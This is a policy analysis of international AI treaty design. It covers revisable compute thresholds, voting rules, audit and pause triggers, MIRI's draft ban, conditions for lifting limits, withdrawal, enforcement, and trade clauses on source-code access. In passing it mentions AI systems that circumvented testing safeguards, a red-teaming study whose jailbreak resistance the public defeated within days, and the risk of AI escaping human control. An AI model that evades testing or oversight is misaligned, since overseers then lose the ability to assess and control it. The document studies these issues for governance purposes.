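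Choosing the number is also a political judgment. *Proving the Negative*, a 2026 War on the Rocks article on arms control lessons for AI agreements, recalls that in early 1963 Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a nuclear test ban, while Washington asked for seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but the two numbers came from political judgments about how much uncertainty to accept, not from the seismologists. Setting an AI threshold requires a similar judgment, because a lower number burdens more developers and a higher one lets more untested models through. Experts can estimate both effects, but they have no special authority to decide which matters more.

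In the United States, the consent objection reached a federal appeals court. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, sued the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) over its rule on critical uses of methyl bromide in 2005. The parties to the Montreal Protocol had decided how much the United States could produce for those uses, and had said that each country should take its existing stocks into account. NRDC argued that the EPA had allowed the full amount without subtracting the stocks. The Clean Air Act permits exemptions for critical uses only to the extent that they are consistent with the Protocol, so NRDC argued that the parties' decisions bound the agency.

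In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006), the D.C. Circuit rejected this argument. It described the decisions as "post-ratification side agreements" among 189 nations, and held that they were not law within the meaning of the Clean Air Act and that federal courts could not enforce them. If they were law, the court reasoned, Congress had either given lawmaking power to an international body or allowed changes to a treaty without the president's signature and the Senate's ratification. The court treated this constitutional doubt as a reason to read the statute narrowly, without holding that Congress may never do either. Lexplug's summary of the case, *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency*, explains that states could still press one another over the decisions in negotiations. In January 2008 the same court rejected a challenge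 to the 2007 exemption, according to ELR's *Natural Resources Defense Council v. EPA* (2008).

Adjustments have a stronger legal basis in American law than decisions do. Congress had defined the Montreal Protocol to include adjustments, and both sides in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* agreed that the decisions on methyl bromide were not adjustments. Edwards, in his concurring opinion, called the holding "precise and limited". But the Senate does not vote on adjustments either, so a case about one could raise the same constitutional doubt.

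Drafters who want American courts to enforce a revised AI threshold should therefore make revisions expressly binding in the treaty's main text, as Article 2(9) of the Montreal Protocol does for adjustments, and hope that Congress writes the annex into law along with any later revisions. Congress may prefer to adopt only the version in force on a fixed date. When it put the 2005 phase-out of methyl bromide into the Clean Air Act, it tied the EPA to the Protocol's schedule "as in effect on October 21, 1998" and forbade a stricter one. A faster schedule adopted later would have bound the United States as a party, but the EPA could not have applied it without a new act of Congress. Fixing the date lets a legislature control every change, but it gives up the speed that the annex was meant to provide.

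### What the protections for outvoted states cost

An opt-out, as in SOLAS, answers the objection most directly, since a government that objects in time is not bound by the change. But the treaty would then have two thresholds, and the governments most likely to object to a lower one are those whose companies it would burden. If most frontier developers are based in the 14 objecting countries, the lower threshold would not apply to them, even though the other 46 had accepted it.

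SOLAS offsets this by letting other countries disregard certificates from a country that objects to a rule change. An AI treaty could do the same and let parties keep out models that developers have tested only under the old rule. That would put real pressure on a company that sells access to its model abroad, but it would do little about a model that anyone can download, or one that harms people in countries where nobody sells it.

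Limits on what the treaty body may change also protect parliaments, because parliaments then know in advance how far a vote can go. Drafters could write a range into the main text, so that the parties may set the threshold anywhere between 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP but need an amendment to go outside that range. The ozone convention sets more general limits. It restricts annexes to scientific, technical and administrative matters, and a change to an annex that would in effect amend the main text cannot take effect until the parties have amended the main text.

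Limits on what can be changed through an annex may cause problems for AI agreements. Computation is an imperfect measure of what a model can do, and the parties may come to prefer another one. A body that can change only the computation threshold could not switch to a new measure, because that would need ratification, as adding a new substance to the Montreal Protocol does. Drafters could instead let the annex define how the parties identify a frontier model, by computation or otherwise. That would last longer, but parliaments would have to approve a much less predictable power. The wording of a limit can also cause disputes. If an annex may contain only technical matters, as in the chemical weapons rules, opponents of a tenfold cut in the threshold will say that the cut is political, and the 1963 precedent gives their argument some support.

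Drafters can also weight the majority so that no group of states can outvote another. The Montreal Protocol's original 1987 text, as published by UNEP, required the states voting for an adjustment to account for at least half of the parties' total consumption of the controlled chemicals. The parties later replaced that rule with a requirement for separate majorities of developing and developed countries, which let developing countries as a group block an adjustment even though they had consumed little.

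An AI treaty that weighted votes by computing capacity would follow the 1987 model and would in practice give the United States a veto, perhaps shared with China. The weighting might persuade both to join, but the parties could never tighten a rule on the leading developers without the consent of those developers' governments. Requiring separate majorities, one among states with frontier developers and one among the rest, would spread power a little more widely. If the first group had only a handful of members, though, two or three of them could block any change.

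A government that loses the vote and has no opt-out can still leave the treaty. In Helfer's survey, 60 percent of a sample of 142 mostly bilateral treaties had a withdrawal clause, and few such clauses require a reason. The usual notice period is six or twelve months. An adjustment on the ozone model takes effect within six months, so a state that has to give twelve months' notice would be bound by the new rule for half a year before its withdrawal took effect. Drafters could make the two periods the same length, although easy withdrawal weakens the commitment.

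### Who writes the numbers, and in which direction

Governments vote on changes to an annex, but the experts who draft them strongly influence the result. Few states employ people who can judge whether a test for a frontier model works. Most people with that expertise work for the developers or recently did. A company would like the annex to contain tests that its own models already pass, and might welcome a threshold low enough to require testing that smaller rivals cannot afford.

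*America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) answers the same worry about a proposed American agency for reviewing AI security. Rasser's example is from June 2026, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop providing two models to foreigners, and the company shut them down for everyone. According to Rasser, the order came after Amazon's chief executive told the Treasury secretary about reports that Amazon researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards. Rasser argues that without a proper institution, unchecked claims by private companies already decide public outcomes, so an agency with protections against capture would be an improvement.

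The argument is weaker for a treaty body, because its mistakes bind dozens of countries at once. It is weaker still for a body with strong powers, such as the one in Scher (2025), *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* That body would enforce a ban on large training runs.

The older treaties reduce the danger of captured expert panels by separating advice from decisions. Under the Montreal Protocol, expert panels assess the evidence and governments vote. Governments can therefore resist a captured panel's advice, but they can also delay action when the panel has not been captured. In November 2003, two expert groups had made recommendations on the methyl bromide exemptions, but the parties deadlocked and needed an extra meeting the following March, according to the D.C. Circuit.

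Parties can also use the procedure to loosen the rules. Governments with large investments in AI may press for a higher threshold just when their companies are about to cross the current one. In the 60-party treaty, 36 votes could raise the threshold to 10^27 as well as lower it to 10^25, and under the ozone procedure the outvoted parties would have no right to object. If the treaty copies the Montreal Protocol's rule that parties may take stricter measures than it requires, the outvoted parties could keep the old threshold in their own countries, but they could no longer hold other parties to it.

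The 1987 text of the Montreal Protocol made a scheduled cut harder to cancel than its controls were to tighten. It required the main ozone-depleting chemicals to be cut to half of their 1986 level, starting in 1998. The parties could call off the cut only by a two-thirds vote of states that together accounted for at least two-thirds of consumption. Tightening the controls also took a two-thirds vote, but those states had to account for only half of consumption. An AI treaty could make loosening harder in a similar way, by requiring three-quarters of the votes to raise a threshold and two-thirds to lower one. With 54 parties voting, 40 votes would be enough to lower the threshold, but raising it would take 41.

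Requiring a higher majority to remove a test makes mistakes harder to undo. Governments know that early AI tests will often turn out to be useless or badly designed. A government that doubts it could get rid of a bad test may refuse to vote for it. Drafters could require the higher majority only for changes to the threshold and let two-thirds of the parties replace one test with another. Someone would then have to check that the new test is not simply easier to pass.

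## Limits and triggers agreed in advance

When parties vote to change an annex, they usually know whose companies the change will hurt. Governments can avoid some of the bargaining this causes by agreeing on the demanding obligations when they write the treaty, along with what will make each one start, tighten or loosen.

The argument for agreeing on limits and triggers in advance is mostly about timing. If a dangerous model appears, governments that have already agreed on a response do not have to spend months negotiating one. Governments also find strict rules harder to accept once a company in their country has spent billions of dollars on a model that those rules would keep off the market. A duty that has not yet started requires little of governments, so those that disagree about the danger can sign the same text, and those that expect AI to stay harmless can believe the duty will never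 apply to them.

This last advantage depends on where the drafters set the trigger. Some proposals put it at a point that many models have already passed.

### Audits that start at a threshold

Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten review earlier proposals in *International Agreements on AI Safety* and then propose a "Conditional AI Safety Treaty". Once a model crossed a compute threshold, AI safety institutes (public bodies that several governments have set up to test models) would examine it at intervals during its development, with access to its inner workings as well as its answers. Accredited private firms could check how well the developer guards the model against theft and how it manages risk. The institutes could also demand a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the risk stays below a set level. If they judged the risk unacceptable, states would have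 to make the developer pause. The treaty would cover military as well as civilian models.

The plan has no number for the threshold, because the institutes would set and revise it. Elsewhere, Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil suggest 10^21 FLOP, while the campaign group PauseAI suggests 10^25, which is ten thousand times higher and matches the figure in the EU's AI Act. Proposals also differ on how often to revise the threshold. Miotti and Wasil want the parties to meet at least once a year to review it, while Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler suggest revising it as often as "every couple of months".

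A harder problem is that the decision to pause depends on tests that scientists do not yet trust. The British institute has said that evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. Luca Righetti, whom the review cites, points out that a model that fails a test of dangerous knowledge is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous, because it may answer questions about biology and still be unable to help an amateur make a weapon. A government that wanted to protect its leading company could use this argument against almost any order to pause. Righetti therefore proposes tests that would persuade a sceptic, such as a controlled trial of whether non-experts can make a bioweapon with the model's help.

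Miotti and Wasil would instead make the developer prove that its model is safe. Drafters should settle in advance who bears the burden of proof, since the evidence will often be inconclusive and the side with the burden will then lose. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty is closer to Miotti and Wasil's approach, because the institutes have to be convinced that the risk is acceptable.

The plan also leaves much of the testing to the developer's own country. Other researchers cited in the review expect an institute may get the deepest access only to models developed in its own jurisdiction, so institutes in other countries would have to accept its results. Each government would then largely control the trigger for its own industry.

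### A trigger that only calls a meeting

The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, signed by 22 leaders, suggests a different trigger. In the text that the President of Finland published, the proposed international institution could "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". A capability threshold depends on what a model can do, such as break into well-defended computer networks, rather than on how much computation went into training it. The call does not name any such capability, or suggest who would decide that a model had crossed a threshold or what governments would have to do once they met. The leaders of the United States and China, where most frontier developers work, did not sign it.

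Few governments would refuse a duty to meet, but if they have agreed only to meet, they will start negotiating just when an advance agreement was supposed to save them time. Drafters could add a default, for example that the developer may not release the model until the meeting has ended or sixty days have passed. Governments that objected to any restriction would then have a reason to attend and decide quickly.

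Another weakness of capability triggers is that nobody can test a model before it exists. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation, argues in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that governments have to halt development before anyone trains a dangerous system. Afterwards they would have to control use of the model as well as training, and controls on use would be more invasive. Capability triggers also depend on reliable tests, and the leaders' own text mentions AI systems that have circumvented testing safeguards.

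### A ban above a fixed limit

MIRI would prefer to limit what models can do, but because nobody can confidently predict that before training, its draft limits computation instead. Parties would ban every training run above 10^24 FLOP. Between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer would have to submit its code, give supervised access to its data, get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and use only techniques on an approved list. Below 10^22, it would need no permission. Many existing models exceed the 10^24 limit, so the draft sets a separate ceiling of 10^23 FLOP on further training of models that predate the agreement.

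Companies could keep selling access to their existing models. They would also keep ownership of their chips, but any cluster with more capacity than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to be in a monitored facility. The agreement's technical body could allow larger training runs for self-driving cars, medical technology and other uses that its Director-General considered safe. But governments would ban research that advances AI toward superintelligence. MIRI admits that banning research is controversial and "normally a bad idea".

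The thresholds for chips and training work together. MIRI calculates that 16 H100s would need about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24. A small company with that many chips could therefore do modest training without supervision, but it could not practically reach the banned range.

MIRI chose a limit of 10^24 FLOP because it expects models trained below that level with 2025 methods to be safe. The limit is about a third of the 3 × 10^24 FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025. MIRI describes the gap as a buffer against better algorithms. But it cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given ability falls threefold each year, and at that rate the buffer would last about a year.

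### Who may move the limit

Because the limit will need to change, the procedure for changing it matters as much as the number. In MIRI's draft, the council that governs the treaty initially has two members, the United States and China, and each has a veto. An earlier draft, on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has a council of 15 states, made up of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected members (Article III).

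| | Earlier draft | MIRI draft, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency change to the limit | Director-General, for 30 days | Director-General, for 30 days |
| Lasting change to the limit | Majority of the council | The United States and China must both agree |
| Exempting a type of training from the limit | Two-thirds of the council | Technical body, unless either country vetoes it |
| Training between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Allowed if the agency does not respond within 30 days | Needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors |
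| Amending the main articles | Any party can block it | The United States and China must both agree |

MIRI says that the new structure reflects where power over AI lies, and that an agreement is easier to adapt when few states have to approve a change. The two governments would also be more likely to sign a treaty in which nobody can outvote them. MIRI adds that the consensus rule protects the agreement against short-term pressure to relax it.

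The same rule also makes the limit difficult to tighten, which is the more serious problem if algorithms keep improving. Suppose the limit stays at 10^24 FLOP and the computation needed for a given ability falls threefold each year. After two years, a company training at the limit could build a model that would have taken 9 × 10^24 FLOP when the treaty was signed. To keep the limit equally strict, the two governments would have to agree every year to cut it by two-thirds, so either could loosen the treaty by withholding its agreement. The Director-General could lower the limit in an emergency, but the old limit would return after thirty days unless both governments approved the change.

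Under the earlier draft, a majority could keep the lower limit in place even if Washington or Beijing objected. If only the minimum of ten council members attended, six votes would be enough to keep the limit or to raise it. Under Article IV of *If Anyone Builds It*, exempting self-driving cars takes two-thirds of the council, so raising the limit for everybody would be easier than making an exception for one harmless use.

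Drafters could make the limit tighten by default, for instance by two-thirds every year, unless both governments agreed to keep it where it was. A government that wanted a looser rule would then need the other's consent. But if algorithmic progress slowed, perhaps because the ban on research was working, the scheduled cuts could stop harmless training. Drafters could reduce this risk by linking each cut to evidence. MIRI's draft already allows the technical body to test models trained within the permitted range to see whether the limits need revising. The treaty could require a cut whenever those tests showed that models trained at the limit had passed an agreed level of ability.

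### Conditions for lifting a limit

Governments will also want to know when a ban ends. MIRI suggests possible conditions, including years of success in alignment research (the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend) and strong controls on misuse, but the draft articles do not include them, and the treaty has unlimited duration. Finke (2026) takes up this question in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*. He assumes an agreement among China and the NATO countries that caps training computation, and calls a condition that raises the cap a relaxation condition.

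None of the arms control and environmental treaties that Finke surveyed set out criteria for ending the whole treaty. They mostly deal with a state that wants to leave before the treaty has achieved its goal. He therefore had to work out for himself what a good relaxation condition would look like, and he uses four criteria:

- **Accuracy:** the condition should be met only when the risk has really fallen, even if companies try to satisfy it without making AI safer.
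- **Verifiability:** everyone should be able to tell whether the condition has been met.
- **Preservation of sovereignty:** states should keep a plausible way out if their view of the risks changes.
- **Precedent:** similar conditions should have worked in earlier agreements.

Finke ranks accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. He assumes that governments willing to sign such an agreement would fear AI about as much as governments feared nuclear war in the 1960s, and would therefore care most about judging the risk accurately. He then rates seven types of condition.

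| Type of condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No relaxation condition | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| One shared worldwide AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
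| Conditions to be specified later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

Every type of condition for ending a ban has at least one serious weakness. A fixed time limit is easy to check, but developers who expect the agreement to lapse can spend the last year preparing to train much larger models. A condition based on incidents is open to sabotage, since anyone who wants to keep the ban can cause an incident. The incident record also provides little evidence about models that the ban has kept anyone from building. If the ban ends only once a global development project is set up, any state whose participation is required can keep the ban in force by staying out.

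Progress in preparedness, which covers both safety research and society's ability to cope with AI, is the only type that scores high on accuracy. But Finke considers it an open problem to decide when progress is sufficient. In one of his examples, a 2025 study by Zou and colleagues, paid testers spent a total of 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful output, and none succeeded in all ten test cases. After the system opened to the public, several people did so within five days. The system would have met a relaxation condition based on the private test, even though the public soon defeated it.

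Finke therefore recommends applying the limit from the start and choosing the conditions later. The limit would last five years, while a new organisation worked out proposals for relaxing it. The proposals would need the parties' acceptance and would have to deal with AI systems that escape human control, catastrophic misuse and severe damage to society. If the parties could not agree within five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. In the meantime, a state could withdraw at four months' notice because of extraordinary events.

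Finke takes the ozone convention as his model for postponing the details. Its parties accepted no binding cuts at first, but he thinks AI develops too fast to begin without binding restrictions. He also expects the organisation to write better conditions after seeing how the restrictions affect safety research.

The plan is weak if negotiations fail, because the agreement ends after five years unless the parties agree to continue it. A government that wants to resume unlimited training can reject every proposed condition and then refuse an extension, while a cautious government has no equivalent way to keep the cap. Finke suggests that the agreement could name a smaller group of states whose consent would be enough to move to the next phase, so that one minor party could not block progress. This would not help if the reluctant government were the United States or China, since both would surely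 belong to the group.

A cap on computation alone would also weaken greatly during those years. Finke acknowledges that the cap would not pause AI development. If the computation needed for a given ability fell threefold each year, a model trained at a limit of 10^24 FLOP at the end of the fifth year would match one that needed 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP at the start. The organisation would have to decide whether it was safe to relax a limit that had, in effect, already loosened by a factor of 243.

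### Leaving early

Finke bases the four-month notice period on a scenario in which a state outside the agreement, previously far behind, obtains enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts building a data centre to house them. The parties then need to be able to leave in time to stay ahead. According to data Finke cites from the research group Epoch AI, the fastest completed frontier data centre took around four months to build, and the fastest planned build for one that uses a gigawatt of power is twelve months. Four months' notice would let a party resume larger training runs at about the time the newcomer's site was ready.

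Finke compares the four-month notice period for withdrawal with those in 86 international agreements that Barbara Koremenos and Allison Nau analysed in 2010. Four months is at the 28th percentile, shorter than most but well within the normal range. The Biological Weapons Convention requires three months' notice, for example, and the Paris climate agreement requires a year. Governments have accepted periods this short, but whether four months is right for AI depends on how fast a rival can build, and Finke notes that building times may fall. He would leave out the withdrawal clause if no state outside the agreement had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI.

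Finke's scenario covers protecting a party from an outsider, but the other parties also need protection from a party that leaves. A government whose companies already have large data centres would not need to build anything, so it could give notice, spend four months preparing, and then begin a training run of any size. The other parties would have the same four months to persuade it to stay or to prepare their own runs, and the agreement might well collapse before the notice period ended.

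MIRI wrote its draft with this danger in mind. Its withdrawal clause, which closely follows Article XV in *If Anyone Builds It*, requires twelve months' notice. During that year the departing state must give up or disable all its large clusters of AI chips and its equipment for making advanced chips. If it later tried to build superintelligence, the remaining parties could respond with sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, military strikes. These terms would heavily penalize leaving, but they would also discourage governments from joining. They might not bind a great power that had decided to leave, since it could refuse to surrender its chips. MIRI mentions stronger safeguards that it left out of the draft, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's chips.

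Both plans let a state leave when extraordinary events have occurred, and under MIRI's wording the departing state decides whether those events have endangered its supreme interests. The United States relied on such a clause when it left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, citing the threat of missile attacks by terrorists and rogue states. North Korea did the same when it left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and the UN still does not recognise that withdrawal. Drafters of an AI agreement could at least specify which events would count, such as a training run above the limit by a non-member state. A government could still leave for other reasons, but would find it harder to present its departure as lawful.

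### When the number stops measuring the danger

A compute threshold measures the amount of computation as a substitute for what governments care about, which is whether a model is dangerous. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article on the law-ai.org website, calls a legal rule misspecified when its substitute measure no longer serves the rule's purpose. Such a rule may cover too little, too much, or both.

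In arms control, for example, the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 prohibited states from placing nuclear weapons "in orbit around the Earth". The Soviet Union soon developed a missile that entered an orbital path but came down on its target before completing an orbit, so it was never legally in orbit. The United States and the Soviet Union did not agree to ban such missiles until 1979.

A statement of purpose may not extend a precise rule to cases its wording leaves out. In 1992 the US Congress passed a law on royalties for digital music recorders, with a definition that left out recordings stored on computer hard drives. When the recording industry sued the maker of an early MP3 player, the court recognised that its reading would "effectively eviscerate" the law, but it followed the plain words. Similarly, if an AI treaty regulated training runs above 10^25 FLOP, no interpreter could read it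 to include a dangerous model trained with half as much.

Recent research suggests that compute thresholds will go out of date quickly. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. MIRI's treaty sets a limit of 10^24 FLOP and requires no permission below 10^22 FLOP. At the threefold rate, after a little over four years developers could match a model trained at the limit without needing permission. At the sixtyfold rate, they could do so in less than fourteen months. Sixteen unsupervised H100 chips could then train such a model in about a week. *The Closing Window* concludes that if this progress continues, limits on computation would eventually become unworkable, for example if a single consumer chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

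Only very tight caps on computation would dramatically slow this progress, according to *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), and caps probably need to be combined with other measures, such as legal frameworks. This supports MIRI's decision to restrict research as well, however unwelcome that is. MIRI believes that governments could check compliance because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. But while inspectors can count chips, they would have to rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence to find out what a few researchers had discovered.

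Developers can also make a model more capable without a large new training run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes three ways to do this: giving the model more computation when it answers a question, using a larger model to train a smaller one, and fine-tuning an existing model. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 percent of the computation used in the original training. MIRI's separate ceiling of 10^23 FLOP on further training is meant to limit fine-tuning, but it would still allow ordinary fine-tuning of any existing model trained with up to 10^25 FLOP, because 1 percent of 10^25 is 10^23.

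Critics object to compute as a measure, as well as to how quickly it goes out of date. Frazier and Reddie's *Why Context, Not Compute, Is the Key to AI Governance* (2025) calls compute a flawed indicator because small models can cause harm in sensitive settings. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) warns that a single threshold misses harmful systems below it and catches large ones that have nothing to do with weapons.

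Supporters of compute thresholds accept much of this. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls them a pragmatic but indirect measure of risk, and defends them because governments can measure computation objectively and act early. It recommends letting regulators revise thresholds quickly, as the European Commission can under the EU's AI Act without full parliamentary approval. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* argues that a threshold should act as a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny, and that regulators need a way to update it.

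This defence is much stronger for a trigger than for a ban. If a harmless model crosses the threshold in the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, its developer pays for an audit and then continues. Under MIRI's draft, the developer has to abandon the model unless it obtains an exemption. But the two designs fail in much the same way when a dangerous model stays below the threshold. An audit treaty would also need to lower its threshold more often, because it doesn't ban the research that makes the threshold less effective over time.

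Drafters could use several triggers, any one of which would start the duty to test. These might be a training run that exceeds the compute threshold, a smaller model that shows dangerous abilities in an agreed test, or a serious incident caused by a model. Scholefield, Martin and Barten propose something similar, since they would let the institutes add other measures to the compute threshold. Each additional trigger would give governments more to argue about. The ability and incident triggers would also take effect only after someone had built the model, but they would catch cases that the compute threshold misses.

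Finke thinks a limit based directly on dangerous abilities might not need conditions for relaxing it, because it would restrict only what is dangerous. For now, he prefers limits that are easier to verify, since nobody has defined levels of ability in a way that a determined developer could not evade.

### Whether governments would enforce the limits

Even a well-chosen threshold fails if a government lets its companies ignore it. *Local Detours on a Narrow Path* studies this problem in China. It examines *A Narrow Path*, a treaty proposal from the campaign group ControlAI that starts with a 20-year moratorium on the most powerful models. Under the proposal, national regulators with "adequate independence from political decision-making" would license models above a certain size and could shut down projects that broke the rules.

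The critique argues that Chinese regulators lack that independence. In 2020, for example, the securities regulator stopped the stock market launch of Ant Group, a financial technology company, at the last minute under pressure from the central authorities. Local officials may also protect companies that bring growth and prestige. During the clean air campaign of 2013 to 2017, officials in the provinces of Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors until Beijing sent its own inspectors. An AI company protected in this way might train several models below the threshold and merge them into a more capable one, while regulators checked only the paperwork.

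The critique also suggests solutions. China's civil nuclear regulators work within ministries led by the Communist Party, yet they cooperate with inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency. An AI treaty could likewise require competent regulators and outside verification without insisting on political independence. It could also give local authorities equipment and training, which would let the international body see what they were doing. MIRI's plan depends even less on Chinese regulators, because American inspectors would attend each supervised training run and the United States would gather its own intelligence.

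These comparisons from other industries show how enforcement could fail, but not how Beijing would treat an AI agreement it chose to sign. The Ant Group case can also support the view that enforcement could succeed, since it shows that the central government can stop a powerful company overnight. AI safety also has some support within China. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes the creation of CnAISDA, China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes, as a victory for Chinese policy advocates who had long warned of catastrophic risks, although CnAISDA's domestic influence was still uncertain.

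The critique's last objection, which applies to every major power, is that governments tend to leave treaties when their interests change. It cites North Korea's exit from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the American exit from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and Russia's exit from the treaty on conventional forces in Europe. It also suggests that the United States and the leading AI companies may currently be a greater obstacle than China. Some American analysts reject such agreements outright. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) stresses that AI could greatly increase a state's power, which is why the United States and China are investing so heavily in it.

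The critique proposes keeping both countries in the agreement through sanctions for leaving and rewards for staying, such as access to advanced chips and foreign markets. Chips are a strong incentive for China only while it cannot make enough of its own, so this incentive will weaken as Chinese manufacturers catch up. A promise to share the profits of any safe and highly capable AI that a party develops would remain an incentive for longer, because even a country that makes all its own chips cannot be sure that its companies will develop such AI first.

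## Exclusions that protect future national safety rules

Governments that cannot agree on a shared limit can still regulate AI at home, unless they have already signed an agreement that stops them. In many trade agreements, governments promise to keep markets open, to let companies keep their software secret or to supply a technology. Negotiators wrote most of these promises without AI safety in mind, so a government that adopts a safety rule years later may break one of them.

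That government could ask its partners to amend the agreement, but they could refuse or demand a concession. It could also keep the rule and defend it in a long dispute, or weaken the rule to avoid one. If the agreement had excluded national AI safety rules from the start, the government would not face this choice.

### What the source-code clauses forbid

Source code is the set of instructions that programmers write for a computer. Some governments have demanded it from foreign companies as a condition of market access. Jones, Collins and colleagues (2024) explain in *AI Governance and the Future of Digital Trade Policy*, a University of Oxford policy brief, that negotiators introduced source-code clauses to protect technology companies from such demands. In these clauses, governments promise not to require access to the code of foreign software, with a few exceptions.

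| Agreement | What a government may not require | When it may still see the code |
|---|---|---|
| Trans-Pacific CPTPP, Article 14.17 | "transfer of, or access to, source code" of mass-market software, as a condition of import, distribution, sale or use | Never under this article, but it may require "modification" of the code to comply with the law |
| Canada–US–Mexico agreement (USMCA), Article 19.16 | "the transfer of, or access to, a source code of software", or an algorithm expressed in it | For a "specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding" |
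| EU–UK trade agreement, Article 207 | "the transfer of, or access to, the source code of software" | When a court or competition authority requires it, or a regulator enforces laws on "public safety with regard to users online" |
| Ten US bilateral deals, 2025–26 | Access to "a particular technology, production process, source code, or other proprietary knowledge", as a condition for doing business | As in the USMCA; Malaysia's deal adds critical infrastructure and prudential supervision |
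| EU–India agreement (2026), Article 9.9 | Transfer of or access to code as a condition of import, export, distribution, sale or use, including for products that contain the software | For investigations, inspections, examinations, enforcement and court cases that serve a legitimate policy objective, and to remedy competition problems |

The CPTPP, a trade pact among Pacific countries that the UK has joined, has the strictest clause on access to source code. The clause lets a government order a company to change its code to comply with the law, but does not let officials look at the code to check. Negotiators settled the text about a decade ago, before governments planned to audit AI.

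In October 2023 the United States withdrew its support for these clauses because it wanted room to regulate AI. But under the second Trump administration it has put them into deals with ten partners, from Argentina to Taiwan. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents companies such as Google and Meta, compares the texts in *Mapping Digital Trade Provisions in Recent Agreements* (2026). In each deal the ban binds only the partner, so Argentina may not demand an American company's code, but the United States makes no matching promise.

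These deals also protect "other proprietary knowledge", which surely includes a model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it behaves. But the exception mentions only source code and algorithms expressed in that code. A regulator investigating an accident could demand the code, but the company could argue that the weights are still protected. The regulator's best answer would be that a demand made during an investigation is not a condition for doing business.

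Older clauses are less clear about weights. Jones and colleagues report that computer scientists have no settled definition of source code, and that a reasonable reader could take the term to include training data, or even the interfaces outsiders use to query a model. If it included those interfaces, a government could not require even the simplest tests.

The American industry group CCIA has asked for an AI annex to the USMCA that would stop governments from demanding model weights as a condition of market access, Tiran Rahimian Bajgiran reports in *Policy Options*. Public Citizen replies in *Big Tech Pushes for More Giveaways in USMCA Negotiations* that auditors sometimes need the weights to find security flaws, verify safety claims and detect dangerous behaviour before it causes harm.

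Source-code clauses have already affected one AI law. *Digital Trade Rulez*, from the trade newsletter Most Favoured Nation, relays a Euractiv report that the European Commission's trade department asked colleagues on 9 April 2021 to narrow the draft of the EU's AI Act. This was little more than three months after the EU and the UK signed their agreement. The department wanted to drop the promise of "full" access to code for outside auditors and market authorities, limit access to checks on high-risk systems, and require confidentiality. The Commission made every change before publishing its proposal later that month.

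The changes were modest, and EU authorities kept real powers to examine AI systems. But officials weakened the draft based on their own reading of the clause, though nobody had brought or threatened a complaint. A government with fewer trade lawyers or a weaker bargaining position might give up more.

### Three ways to write the protection

Drafters can list the situations in which a government may see the code, as every agreement in the table except the CPTPP does. Companies then know when they may have to disclose their code. But the list covers only situations that drafters foresaw, and Jones and colleagues show how often negotiators have had to extend it. The CPTPP allowed no access, the USMCA allowed it case by case, and the UK's later agreement with Ukraine also covers checks by a "designated conformity assessment body", an organisation that certifies products.

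Jones and colleagues still find gaps in the Ukraine text. It does not define those bodies, so it may leave out the private auditing firms the British government hopes to rely on. It does not provide for worker representatives or consumer groups who want to examine a system before an employer or a shop starts using it. It also does not cover disputes settled by arbitration or mediation.

A newer agreement can have weaker exclusions than an older one. One footnote in India's agreement with the UK recognises "algorithmic accountability", and another excludes documents describing an algorithm from the ban. Kushe (2026), in *How India's New Free Trade Agreement with the EU Limits AI Governance*, points out that India's later agreement with the EU has neither. India can ask for them when the parties review the agreement after five years, which is a long time to wait for a rule about AI.

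A broad exclusion names a purpose and leaves the means to each government. The EU uses one for data protection. In its agreement with New Zealand, each party may adopt "measures it deems appropriate" to protect personal data and privacy, and "nothing in this Agreement shall affect" the protection those measures give. If negotiators replaced "personal data and privacy" with "the safety of AI systems", the exclusion would cover tests not yet invented.

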